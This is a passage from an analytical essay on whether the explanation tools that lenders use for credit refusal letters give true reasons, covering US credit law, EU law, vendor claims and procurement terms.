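In the economic models, buyers weigh costs against benefits, but sociologists describe organisations that adopt a practice because others regard it as proper. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that using an accepted technique makes an organisation look rational and modern and "avoids claims of negligence", whether or not the technique works well. Because close inspection might reveal that it doesn't work, organisations tend to inspect as little as possible and to keep their official procedures separate from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies often accept the appearance too.

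A lender might adopt SHAP because other lenders use it and examiners know the name. Its compliance staff could record that every refused applicant got four reasons on time, without anyone recording how many of the reasons were true. The staff may be sincere. Meyer and Rowan think that such organisations depend on people acting in good faith and assuming that everyone else is doing their job properly.

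The theory applies best where results are hard to judge, as in schools. Meyer and Rowan note that when customers can easily evaluate a product, a market often develops and they gain the right to inspect what they buy. A lender can measure its loan losses precisely and has a strong incentive to, so the theory fits its refusal letters much better than it fits the model behind them. Imperfect tests of faithfulness also exist, so a lender that wanted to judge its letters could begin to do so.

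Edelman applied similar ideas to US employment law. Employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and compliance offices. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and later in the courts. Judges were especially likely to rely on these structures when they had to infer an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. A judge also cannot see how a black-box model works.

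In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) examined who won these cases, using a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of structures such as policies as evidence against discrimination without asking whether they were adequate. This doesn't prove that deference decided the cases, since a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited its policies as support. But an examiner could make the same mistake by treating a lender's purchase of an explanation tool as evidence that the reasons the tool gives are true.

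The comparison with credit has limits. US credit law requires a statement of reasons, which an examiner can compare with the model, but the employment statutes didn't explicitly require any of these structures. Some of the structures also worked. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that concrete goals for hiring and promotion increased the number of women and minority managers when someone held the employer accountable for meeting them.

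Checks can also become a formality. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that organisations increasingly formalise their work so that auditors can check it. An auditor can easily confirm that a lender has a written policy, a validation report and a reason on file for every refusal, even if the reasons are false. Power's criticism applies less to a perturbation test, which compares the reason with the model's behaviour. But even that test could become a formality if the vendor chose a measure on which its own tool was sure to do well.

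### Four reasons for not checking

The reasons for not checking differ across these theories, and each calls for a different remedy. Often a mistake mainly harms someone other than the company that bought the explanation. In the earlier postcode example, the applicant went through a long and pointless dispute, while the lender lost almost nothing. Even a free and perfect test might not change what such a lender does, because the lender would have no reason to fix the problem it revealed unless it was fined or successfully sued.

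Another lender might care about accuracy and still find testing too expensive. Much of the cost doesn't depend on how many letters it sends. If a test costs $50,000, as in the invented example, a lender with 1,000 refusals a year pays $50 per letter, while one with 100,000 refusals pays 50 cents. Small lenders would benefit most from a cheaper test or from sharing the cost.

A lender may also avoid a test because it fears the result. Suppose it discovers that a fifth of last year's letters gave a false reason. It can replace the tool, but the letters have already gone out, and an applicant's lawyer could use the record of the test in court. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) suggests that firms making high-stakes decisions might rather give no explanation than one that exposes bias or invites a challenge to the algorithm, though it doesn't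 show how many firms think this way. By the same logic, a lender that has to give reasons might prefer untested ones. A cheaper test wouldn't remove this fear, and harsher penalties for knowing violations could make the lender even less willing to test.

Finally, the buyer may wrongly believe that the tool is accurate. SHAP comes with a proof that only Shapley values meet certain conditions, and a buyer could easily mistake this for proof that the reasons in its letters are right. Specialists can be unsure too. Greene and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Krishna and others in which the vast majority of data scientists, when explanation methods disagreed, either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. A larger fine has little effect on a buyer who sees no risk of paying it, but published test results might be more persuasive.

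Whichever of the four reasons applies, the record shows only that the lender ran no test. One way to distinguish the reasons is to see which lenders start testing when a cheap test becomes available. Lenders that had been put off by the cost should start, while the others would probably continue without testing.

### Incentives for and against accuracy

Companies also have their own reasons to want accurate explanations, and debugging is probably the strongest. Mohammadi and colleagues recount a case from the mid-1990s, when researchers trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The network treated patients with asthma as having a lower risk of dying because, in the training data, hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, where most survived. Developers need a faithful explanation to find an error like this, since a merely plausible one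 might leave out asthma.

In the invented example, the faithful tool saves only $40,000 in expected fines when the chance of a test is 1%. If it also saved $160,000 a year in debugging, it would pay for itself. It could also pay for itself by helping the lender avoid bad loans. A lender with $100 million in loans would save $200,000 a year by finding a fault that had raised annual losses by 0.2 percentage points. But the lender gets these benefits only if its developers use the explanations to improve the model. If the developers use one tool and the compliance department uses another for the letters, as may happen, the applicants gain nothing.

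Lawsuits and reputational damage can also make inaccurate explanations expensive, but only if someone discovers the inaccuracy. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that help buyers who can't judge quality. A guarantee puts the risk on the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. But a guarantee against false reasons would be of little use without a test to identify them. A refused applicant would also find it difficult to retaliate, because they were never the vendor's customer, though other lenders could stop buying the tool if its failures became public.

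A company may also improve its reputation with explanations that only look good. Greene and colleagues note that a firm might offer explanations as a "symbolic commitment" to fairness, to set itself apart from competitors. An unfaithful explanation could serve this purpose just as well as a faithful one, at least until someone tested it.

Paying companies more for explanations doesn't necessarily make the explanations more accurate. Greene and colleagues propose a platform on which advertisers would bid to place advertisements beside a company's explanation of a decision, and the company would receive part of the revenue. A job applicant who learns that Python experience would have got her an interview might see an advertisement for a Python course, and a refused borrower might see one for debt consolidation.

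Greene and colleagues warn that such a platform could create perverse incentives. They expect advertisements beside refusals to be worth more than those beside approvals, since refused applicants are looking for a way to succeed. A lender could therefore earn more by refusing more applicants, and could gain from letting its model get worse. It could also add unnecessary factors to an explanation to attract more advertisers, which Greene and colleagues call a spam explanation, or choose whichever of several possible explanations brought in the most money. Advertisers would pay for the applicant's attention and could profit from it even if the reason in the letter was false.

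### Three predictions

If buyers often have little reason to check explanations, we would expect purchase terms to require that a product provide them but seldom that they be accurate. A buyer can see whether a product gives explanations by looking at it, but needs a test to find out whether they are accurate. Contracts that set a minimum score on a named test, or that refund the buyer if the tool fails, would be evidence against this prediction.

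Poor explanation tools should survive alongside good ones. Buyers of these tools differ from one another more than the car buyers in Akerlof's simplest case, where bad products drive out good ones. Some can test what they buy and some need accurate explanations for debugging, so good tools should keep some customers, while poor tools should keep the buyers who can't or don't check. If poor tools quickly lost customers after bad test results came out, that would show that buyers are more attentive than these theories suggest.

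Explanations should be more accurate where errors cost the buyer money. A tool that a lender uses to find expensive faults in its own model should be more accurate than the one it uses for refusal letters. The letters should also become more accurate once the lender faces a serious risk of fines or lawsuits. If they don't, the main obstacle might be that explanations are hard to test or that lenders trust the tool too much, in which case making lenders pay for their mistakes would not be enough.

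## Do explanation laws require true reasons, and does anyone check?

A lender's gain from accurate explanations depends partly on what the law requires and how likely anyone is to check. US credit law plainly requires the reasons in a refusal letter to be true. European law mostly requires explanations that people can understand, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that they must also describe what the company actually did. Neither system specifies how companies should test an explanation, and the main US regulator of consumer finance has announced that it is cutting back enforcement.

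### What US credit law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusals. Congress expected this requirement to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they had fallen short. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives a "short residence in the area" and a recent change of job as examples of reasons worth knowing. A false reason defeats both purposes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and put an innocuous reason in the letter.

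Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just write that the applicant scored too low or failed its internal standards. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

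These requirements come close to a legal definition of faithfulness, and they apply even when the true reason sounds odd. If a lender's actual reason was "age of automobile", it must disclose that and can't substitute a more convincing reason, even if the applicant doesn't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

When a lender decides in stages, the interpretation also requires its reasons to come from the stage at which the applicant was refused, whether that was a model's decision or a loan officer's later review. A lender cannot simply copy the reasons that come with a credit score it has bought. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind such a score, but those factors explain only the score, and the lender must still give the reasons for its own refusal.

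### Two permitted methods, two different reasons

The interpretation lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. Its two example methods date from 1982 and suit scorecards, which award points for each factor. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

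The two methods can give different answers. In this invented example, the pass mark is 160 points and the applicant scores 120.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Card use | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Late payments | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 165 | 180 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she falls furthest short on card use, by 20 points. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on credit history, by 25 points, and card use ranks last. A letter that gives only one reason could name either factor and comply with the rule.

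Lenders may also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results. Similarity is easy to check for a scorecard. For example, SHAP produces exactly the shortfalls in the table if the lender uses the same comparison group. But a black-box model has no separate points for each factor, and the 1982 methods include no rule for dividing the joint effect of two factors. An examiner would therefore find it hard to prove that a lender's method was not similar enough, unless it produced a plainly false reason.

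### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB knew that the old examples might not suit new models. In *Innovation spotlight*, a now-archived blog post, the bureau said it wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods were, particularly for deep learning and other complex models. It stressed that the rules were flexible and welcomed new tools. The bureau later added a warning that this description was incomplete and that lenders may not use technology "for which they cannot provide accurate reasons".

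The warning cites Circular 2022-03, in which the bureau explained how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the circulars together barred lenders from using the excuse that a model was too complex to explain. On this reading, a lender that couldn't get accurate reasons from a model would have to stop using it to deny credit.

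The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave only general reasons. The bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require, because other agencies had overlapping powers. It saw no need to protect companies that had relied on the guidance, since guidance is generally not binding. The bureau said it might reissue some of the documents.

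False reasons remained illegal after the bureau withdrew the circular. A circular only explains how the bureau reads the law, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation. But lenders no longer have a current statement from the bureau that complexity is no excuse, and some might now argue that a rough explanation was the best their model allowed.

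The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April 2026 after the bureau received about 64,500 comments, changed Regulation B itself. The rule ends liability for neutral policies that have discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it keeps the duty to give accurate reasons. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

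The rule may nevertheless make true reasons more important. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the rule eliminates statistical analysis of lending practices as a tool for finding unintended bias. Investigators could use such statistics without knowing why a lender had refused any particular person. Intentional discrimination is still illegal under the Act, but to prove it, investigators need evidence of the lender's actual reasons, which a false but innocuous letter could hide.

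### Who inspects US lenders?

Bank examiners are well placed to check explanations because they already review banks' models. From 2011, they used guidance on model risk, which covers how banks should build, validate and oversee their models. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with a new version, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

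The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), could in principle cover explanation tools. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and a SHAP calculation arguably fits that definition. It also discusses how to validate products bought from vendors, so a careful bank could use it to justify testing a purchased explanation tool.

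But a bank faces no penalty for ignoring the guidance, since the regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or lenders that aren't banks. An examiner could still act on a false reason under Regulation B, but would first have to find one, and would have no test results from the bank to work with if it had never tested its tool.

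Other authorities could step in. The CFPB pointed to the powers of the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, bank regulators and the states when it announced its cutback. Some states and cities have their own laws on automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, under a law it re-enacted in May 2026. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits can be accurate without testing any explanation given to a job applicant.

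In the earlier invented example, the more faithful tool paid for itself only if the lender had at least a 5% chance each year of having its reasons tested. If a regulator cuts enforcement, that chance falls unless another authority makes up the difference. Lenders could then have less reason to pay for accuracy, even though the law's wording hasn't changed.

### What "meaningful information" means in Europe

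Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, people can usually demand human review, give their point of view and contest the result. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, and scholars long disagreed about whether the regulation created a right to an explanation.

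The wording left a gap in cases where one company calculated a score and another used it. The lender could say its staff had made the decision, while the credit bureau could say it had only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result.

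A case over a phone contract worth ten euros a month led the Court of Justice to consider what explanations must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing inadequate. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. A second court, in Vienna, then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

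The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the company used and how, and help her challenge the decision. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor an account of every calculation would be enough.

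"Actually applied" is the nearest European equivalent to the American "actually considered or scored". It seems to rule out explanations based on a surrogate model that reaches the same decisions in a different way, because the company never applied the surrogate's procedure to the customer.

The court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and a company can check it by running the model on the changed data.

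Customers usually can't check for themselves whether a company's stated reasons are true. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reviews cases in which people asked companies for source code or scoring formulas. Courts balanced these requests against the companies' commercial interests and concluded that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to enough information to recalculate their score. A company can typically disclose the kinds of data it used and the main factors while keeping the exact model secret.

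Since the 2025 judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs secrecy against access and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could do this without running the model to check whether the explanation is true.

An Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had required less disclosure, holding that companies need only reveal how much each factor counts across all cases. Such figures can be accurate and still mislead an individual. In an example from Górski, income has a weight of 50% in the model overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case. If she saw only the overall weights, she would try to raise her income. These rulings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, which concerns how the company used the customer's own data.

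### Newer European rights

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers in the EU a second right. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a "clear and comprehensible" explanation, including the logic of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also ask for human intervention and a review. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision was only partly automated.

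The directive mentions accuracy in a different paragraph, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using "relevant and accurate information" about the borrower's finances. Their explanation, by contrast, must be clear and comprehensible. A false explanation shouldn't satisfy the directive, since it doesn't describe the logic the lender used. But a borrower or a busy official can judge clarity by reading the letter, while accuracy is much harder to judge.

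The third European right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, applies to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a European consumer organisation, calls this right essential for enforcement and redress.

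Credit applicants might never be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86, even though credit scoring counts as high-risk. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. Someone refused a job because of a similar model's output would have no such directive to rely on.

The phrase "clear and meaningful" also doesn't specify how faithful an explanation has to be. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well they might satisfy the Act. To do so, it has to translate the Act's requirements into technical properties, including faithfulness, and label each one mandatory, desirable or unspecified. Two companies could translate the requirements differently and each design its product around its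 own version.

Other areas of European law may also impose requirements. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanation methods from fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. According to SmarterArticles' summary, a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with the technology fails to do so.

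### Is technical explanation a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski argues that technical explanations can produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies with transparency rules on paper but the customer gains nothing. Developers need numbers and weights to debug a model, but a customer who gets the same output can't understand it or act on it, and it may not reflect the model.

His evidence comes mostly from lawyers. When researchers showed them explanations made with LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM, such as text with the supposedly decisive passages highlighted, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Tax lawyers found these explanations completely unlike the reasoning they were used to. The studies suggest that ordinary borrowers would struggle too, but they didn't test refusal letters. An American letter with four short phrases is much easier to read, so its main weakness is more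 likely to be that the phrases are false.

Górski thinks lenders should justify their decisions as well as explain them technically. Judges justify a ruling with facts, rules and arguments, and they aren't asked to describe the brain activity behind it. A judge who consults an expert must still give her own reasons, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should do the same. He wants these reasons to cover the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them.

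This would probably give borrowers more useful letters, but it could also make false reasons more convincing. In the earlier postcode example, the bank could write a well-argued letter about the applicant's short credit history and cite its lending policy. Those reasons might justify a refusal, but the model would still have refused her because of her postcode. The official US interpretation guards against this by requiring lenders to give the reason they actually used, even if it looks odd.

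A justification is true if someone decides on the grounds it gives. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but a loan officer reviews the refusal, ignores the score and turns her down for her credit history, a letter citing her credit history is accurate. The Consumer Credit Directive's right to human review could therefore make Górski's proposal work. But the proposal makes things worse if the officer only writes a better letter for the model's decision.

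### A true explanation may not expose a wrong decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not help someone overturn a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) study an applicant who was refused a loan she would have repaid. They ask whether common explanation methods can give her good grounds for reversing the refusal, and prove that these methods can at most reveal an error somewhere near her case.

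Suppose a rejected applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that an almost identical applicant with £1 more income would have been approved. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model must have made a mistake, but the explanation doesn't show whether the mistake was refusing her or approving the other applicant.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the paper's example, it indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd to her. If she is right and LIME's formula fits the model well, the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere for cases close to hers. The proof requires the formula's average squared error to be smaller than the variance that loan size alone contributes to the formula's predictions. An applicant who doesn't know how well the formula fits can't draw even this conclusion. Most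 models are wrong somewhere, so showing that this one is too would rarely persuade a lender to change its decision.

The proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which looks for a few facts enough to settle the decision in similar cases). They don't cover SHAP, which lenders commonly use. However, Freiesleben and colleagues argue briefly that a version of Shapley values would do no better, because it depends on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant.

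They recommend other kinds of evidence instead, such as whether equally good models would have made the same decision. Suppose a lender trains ten models in the same way, changing only arbitrary details like the random starting point, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least three models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random would have had at least a 30% chance of making a mistake. That is a much better reason to re-examine her case than an oddity in a neighbouring case.

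The applicant could also show that the lender's data about her are wrong, for example because a court judgment belongs to someone with the same name. Or she could supply relevant facts that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of altered inputs to see whether correcting an entry would change the decision.

What-if access would also let her run a perturbation test on the reason given in her letter, and she has the most at stake in the result. In the postcode example, the test would have spared her the dispute with the credit bureau.

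Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to this kind of evidence, and that standard explanations alone shouldn't count as an adequate effort to comply. Their proofs support the second claim better than the first. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, but it doesn't mention access to the model, and courts have refused to let people recalculate their scores. The researchers also acknowledge that lenders would face extra costs and might reveal commercial secrets. A few what-if queries would reveal much less than the full formula, so a court might accept them as a compromise.

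*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a similarly high standard. By its definition, people can contest a decision only if they have enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. It also cites Grote and Paulo's objection that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. What-if access would avoid some of this difficulty, because a person needs no statistics to see that changing an input did not change the decision.

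### Where the gap lies

A subtler version of the postcode letter can help show whether the law or its enforcement is weaker. In this version, the model uses credit history a little and postcode a lot, but the letter still mentions only "Limited credit experience".

| Rule | What the letter gets wrong | Who could check, apart from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | It omits a principal reason | Bank examiners and other federal or state authorities |
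| GDPR, Article 15 | It misdescribes how the company used her data | A data protection authority or court |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | It arguably misstates how the processing affected the decision | National supervisors |
| AI Act, Article 86, for a similar job refusal | It arguably omits a main element of the decision | Market surveillance authorities, which can obtain source code |

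The letter clearly breaks the American rule and probably breaks the GDPR, but an official could read it without noticing anything wrong. It is on time, specific and easy to understand, and the factor it names is one of the model's inputs. Comparing the letter with a list of inputs would have caught the original version, in which the model ignored credit history entirely, but in this version somebody has to change the credit history and run the model again to find the problem.

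In the United States, then, the main weakness is inspection, since examiners could already treat this letter as a violation under current law. A clearer legal standard would help with closer cases, such as when two valid comparison groups give different reasons or when SHAP splits a joint effect in half. But it would do little about plainly false letters unless regulators also tested some of them.

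The text of European law also has a gap. It explicitly requires clear explanations, but the duty to describe the real procedure rests largely on one court's interpretation of the word "meaningful". The newer rights use similar language, and courts may well read them the same way, but until they do, a company has some room to argue otherwise. Inspections are also harder to start because they often depend on a complaint, and a person who has received a clear and convincing explanation has little reason to complain.

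Regulators could narrow either gap without settling every dispute about how to measure faithfulness. They could pick a few dozen refusals from each lender, have the lender replace the factors named in each one with an approved applicant's values, and ask it to explain any case where the score barely changed. The lender would need a chance to explain because an unchanged score doesn't always mean the stated reason is false. A lender that expected this request would have a reason to run the same check before sending its letters.

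## What do vendors promise, and what do buyers ask for?

Vendors of explanation tools mainly advertise their methods, speed and usefulness with regulators, while buyers, in public purchase terms, mainly ask for explanations that people can understand. When vendors or buyers mention accuracy, they usually mean the accuracy of the model's predictions. Some large banks test whether their explanation tools are accurate, but a company that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to.

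### How explanation became a product

DARPA's 2016 programme helped determine which kinds of explanation companies could later buy. Afroogh and colleagues write that it brought post-hoc techniques such as LIME and Grad-CAM into the mainstream, while inherently interpretable models became an afterthought. They also describe its central aim as gaining users' trust, but users can trust an explanation that is plausible and false.

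After the GDPR made explanation a compliance matter, post-hoc methods probably suited vendors too, because vendors could add them to models that customers already used. Vendors now include explanation features in cloud platforms such as Google Cloud, model-monitoring products such as Fiddler, and software for lenders and banks from firms such as Zest AI and Abrigo.

### What vendors publish

Fiddler lets customers choose among explanation methods, including SHAP and the company's own version of it, or add others. The company explains that both versions only approximate Shapley values, and that the numbers reflect the data as well as the model. It also acknowledges that the reasons given for refusing a loan can depend on whether the tool compares the applicant with others in her region or in her profession.

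Fiddler's version of SHAP can put a confidence interval around each input's attribution score. The interval measures how precisely the tool has estimated an average over many comparison cases. A buyer might mistake it for a measure of faithfulness, but it can't establish whether a lender chose the right comparison cases or whether changing the top-ranked input would change the decision.

The word "accurate" can also mislead. Fiddler's *ExplainMethod*, a reference page for programmers, describes SHAP's numbers as "locally accurate" and promises the "same theoretical guarantees" for the company's own version. In Lundberg and Lee's terminology, local accuracy means only that the numbers add up to the model's output. A compliance officer who doesn't know that could easily read the phrase as a promise that the reasons are true.

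Neither of these pages reports a test of how faithful the explanations are, but customers can run one in the product by changing an input on the screen and immediately seeing the new prediction. This amounts to a perturbation test on a single case.

This check is less useful if Fiddler doesn't have the real model. For customers who can't or don't want to upload their model, Fiddler offers a surrogate that produces "approximate explanations" (*Surrogate Models*). An older version of the page described the surrogate as a set of decision trees trained with general, preset settings. Changing an input would then presumably test the surrogate rather than the lender's model. Fiddler's warning to customers that the explanations are approximate is clear enough, but a standard refusal letter to the applicant wouldn't include it.

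Other vendors' documents put the emphasis in different places.

| Vendor | Method | What the vendor offers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Shapley values estimated by sampling | Google chooses the comparison inputs if the customer doesn't |
| DataRobot | SHAP | A way to address the "accuracy vs. explainability dilemma" |
| H2O.ai, in an older release (*Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*) | Surrogate models, among others | A dashboard of explanations, and reason codes to download |
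| Abrigo | SHAP, LIME or another method | "Clear, defensible explanations" with evidence to support them |

A customer who doesn't choose the comparison inputs lets Google make a decision that can change the reasons in a letter.

"Accuracy" in DataRobot's phrase refers to the model's predictions. Customers supposedly have to choose between complex models, which predict better, and simple ones, which are easier to explain. SHAP lets them keep the complex model and still get an explanation, but this removes the need to choose only if the explanation is faithful.

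Abrigo tells banks that the choice of method matters less than whether the explanations stand up to validation, audits and examinations. But an examiner who never runs the model may be as likely to accept a false explanation as a true one.

Marketing pages tend to make broader claims than manuals. Fiddler, on its page for financial services, says feature attribution helps lenders meet the US duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit. It also tells banks that the 2026 guidance on model risk holds them accountable when generative AI output feeds a traditional credit model, but that guidance is non-binding and doesn't cover generative AI. A vendor of compliance software has an interest in making the rules sound strict. On an older page, Fiddler promised quick explanations for "business stakeholders and regulators" but didn't mention the people subject to the decisions.

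A tool without an accuracy test may still be good. FinRegLab (2023) found that some diagnostic tools can reliably identify important inputs even in complex models. But a buyer can't tell from a method's name whether a particular product does so for its own model.

### What purchase terms ask for

Buyers who want to ask for accuracy have had suitable wording since 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out principles for the US standards agency NIST:

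- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the first two principles with a wrong explanation. They also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A model might correctly predict that an applicant will default, but the reason given for the prediction might be false. They noted that standard measures already existed for decision accuracy, while researchers were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

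When NIST published a draft in 2020, three employees of TruEra, which sold explanation software, objected that its account of explanation missed some nuances of quality, such as accuracy (Datta, Sen and Gopinath, 2020, *Comment Template for First Public Draft*). A vendor that trusts its own tool could gain from a standard that its rivals can't meet.

Purchase terms have mostly stayed closer to the second principle. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a non-binding template for public bodies. An optional article obliges the supplier to help the buyer give affected people a "clear and meaningful explanation", which is almost the wording of Article 86 of the AI Act. The template also has an annex for required levels of accuracy, but these apply to the AI system rather than its explanations, so a supplier could meet a target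 for correctly predicting defaults even if every explanation were false.

The same optional article contains unusually strong terms on verification. The supplier must provide whatever information is needed to explain a particular output and to let affected people verify how the system produced it, including the source code, the datasets and the reasons for choosing the model. A buyer could use this material to test explanations thoroughly, but the article doesn't require a test. A buyer that omits the article gives up an explicit right to the material.

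In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2023 version of the clauses because, by design, they placed no substantive requirements on AI. The 2025 version still leaves each buyer to fill in the annexes on transparency and accuracy, so it gives little help to a public body that doesn't know how to specify a faithful explanation.

Some contract templates use industry practice as the standard for explanations. The *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires off-the-shelf systems to be transparent enough for the buyer to understand and use them appropriately. An optional clause entitles the buyer to information about the logic behind an individual output and the features that contributed to it, "in accordance with best industry practice". The *AI Clauses Project* (2023) from SCL, a British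 association of technology lawyers, has a very similar transparency clause, which Sanchez-Graells cites as an example of the project's reliance on "Good Industry Practice". Under this standard, suppliers can more easily argue that untested explanations are acceptable as such explanations become more common.

*Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*, a list of screening questions for UK government tenders, has two questions under the heading "Explainability". One is how the supplier ensures that explanations are widely available and "understandable to a non-expert audience", and the other is whether it would allow independent audits. Other questions on the list cover the accuracy of the data and of the AI system, but none covers the accuracy of the explanations.

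The practitioner raechipera writes in *Your "Explainable AI" Requirement Isn't Doing What You Think* that US government contracts often have a similar gap. The contracts typically require explanations that end users can understand, vendors respond with SHAP values or saliency maps, and evaluators mark the requirement as met. Vendors' proposals typically don't disclose that SHAP values are estimates. This is one person's impression rather than a count of contracts, and raechipera's firm sells inherently interpretable AI, so it benefits from criticism of these methods.

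FinRegLab suggests a more demanding list for banks, with eleven kinds of information they might request when screening vendors of credit models. One is whether and how the vendor tested its method for producing denial reasons, and what the results were. None of the eleven concerns whether the reasons are easy to understand.

| Document | Asks for understandable explanations? | Asks for accurate explanations? |
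|---|---|---|
| European Commission clauses | Yes, in an optional article | Not directly, but the same article gives access to the means of checking |
| Digital Transformation Agency template, off-the-shelf systems | Yes | Not directly, and it relies partly on industry practice |
| UK tender questions (*Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*) | Yes | No, but they ask about independent audits |
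| Typical US government wording, according to raechipera | Yes | No |
| FinRegLab list for banks | No | Yes, it asks for test results |

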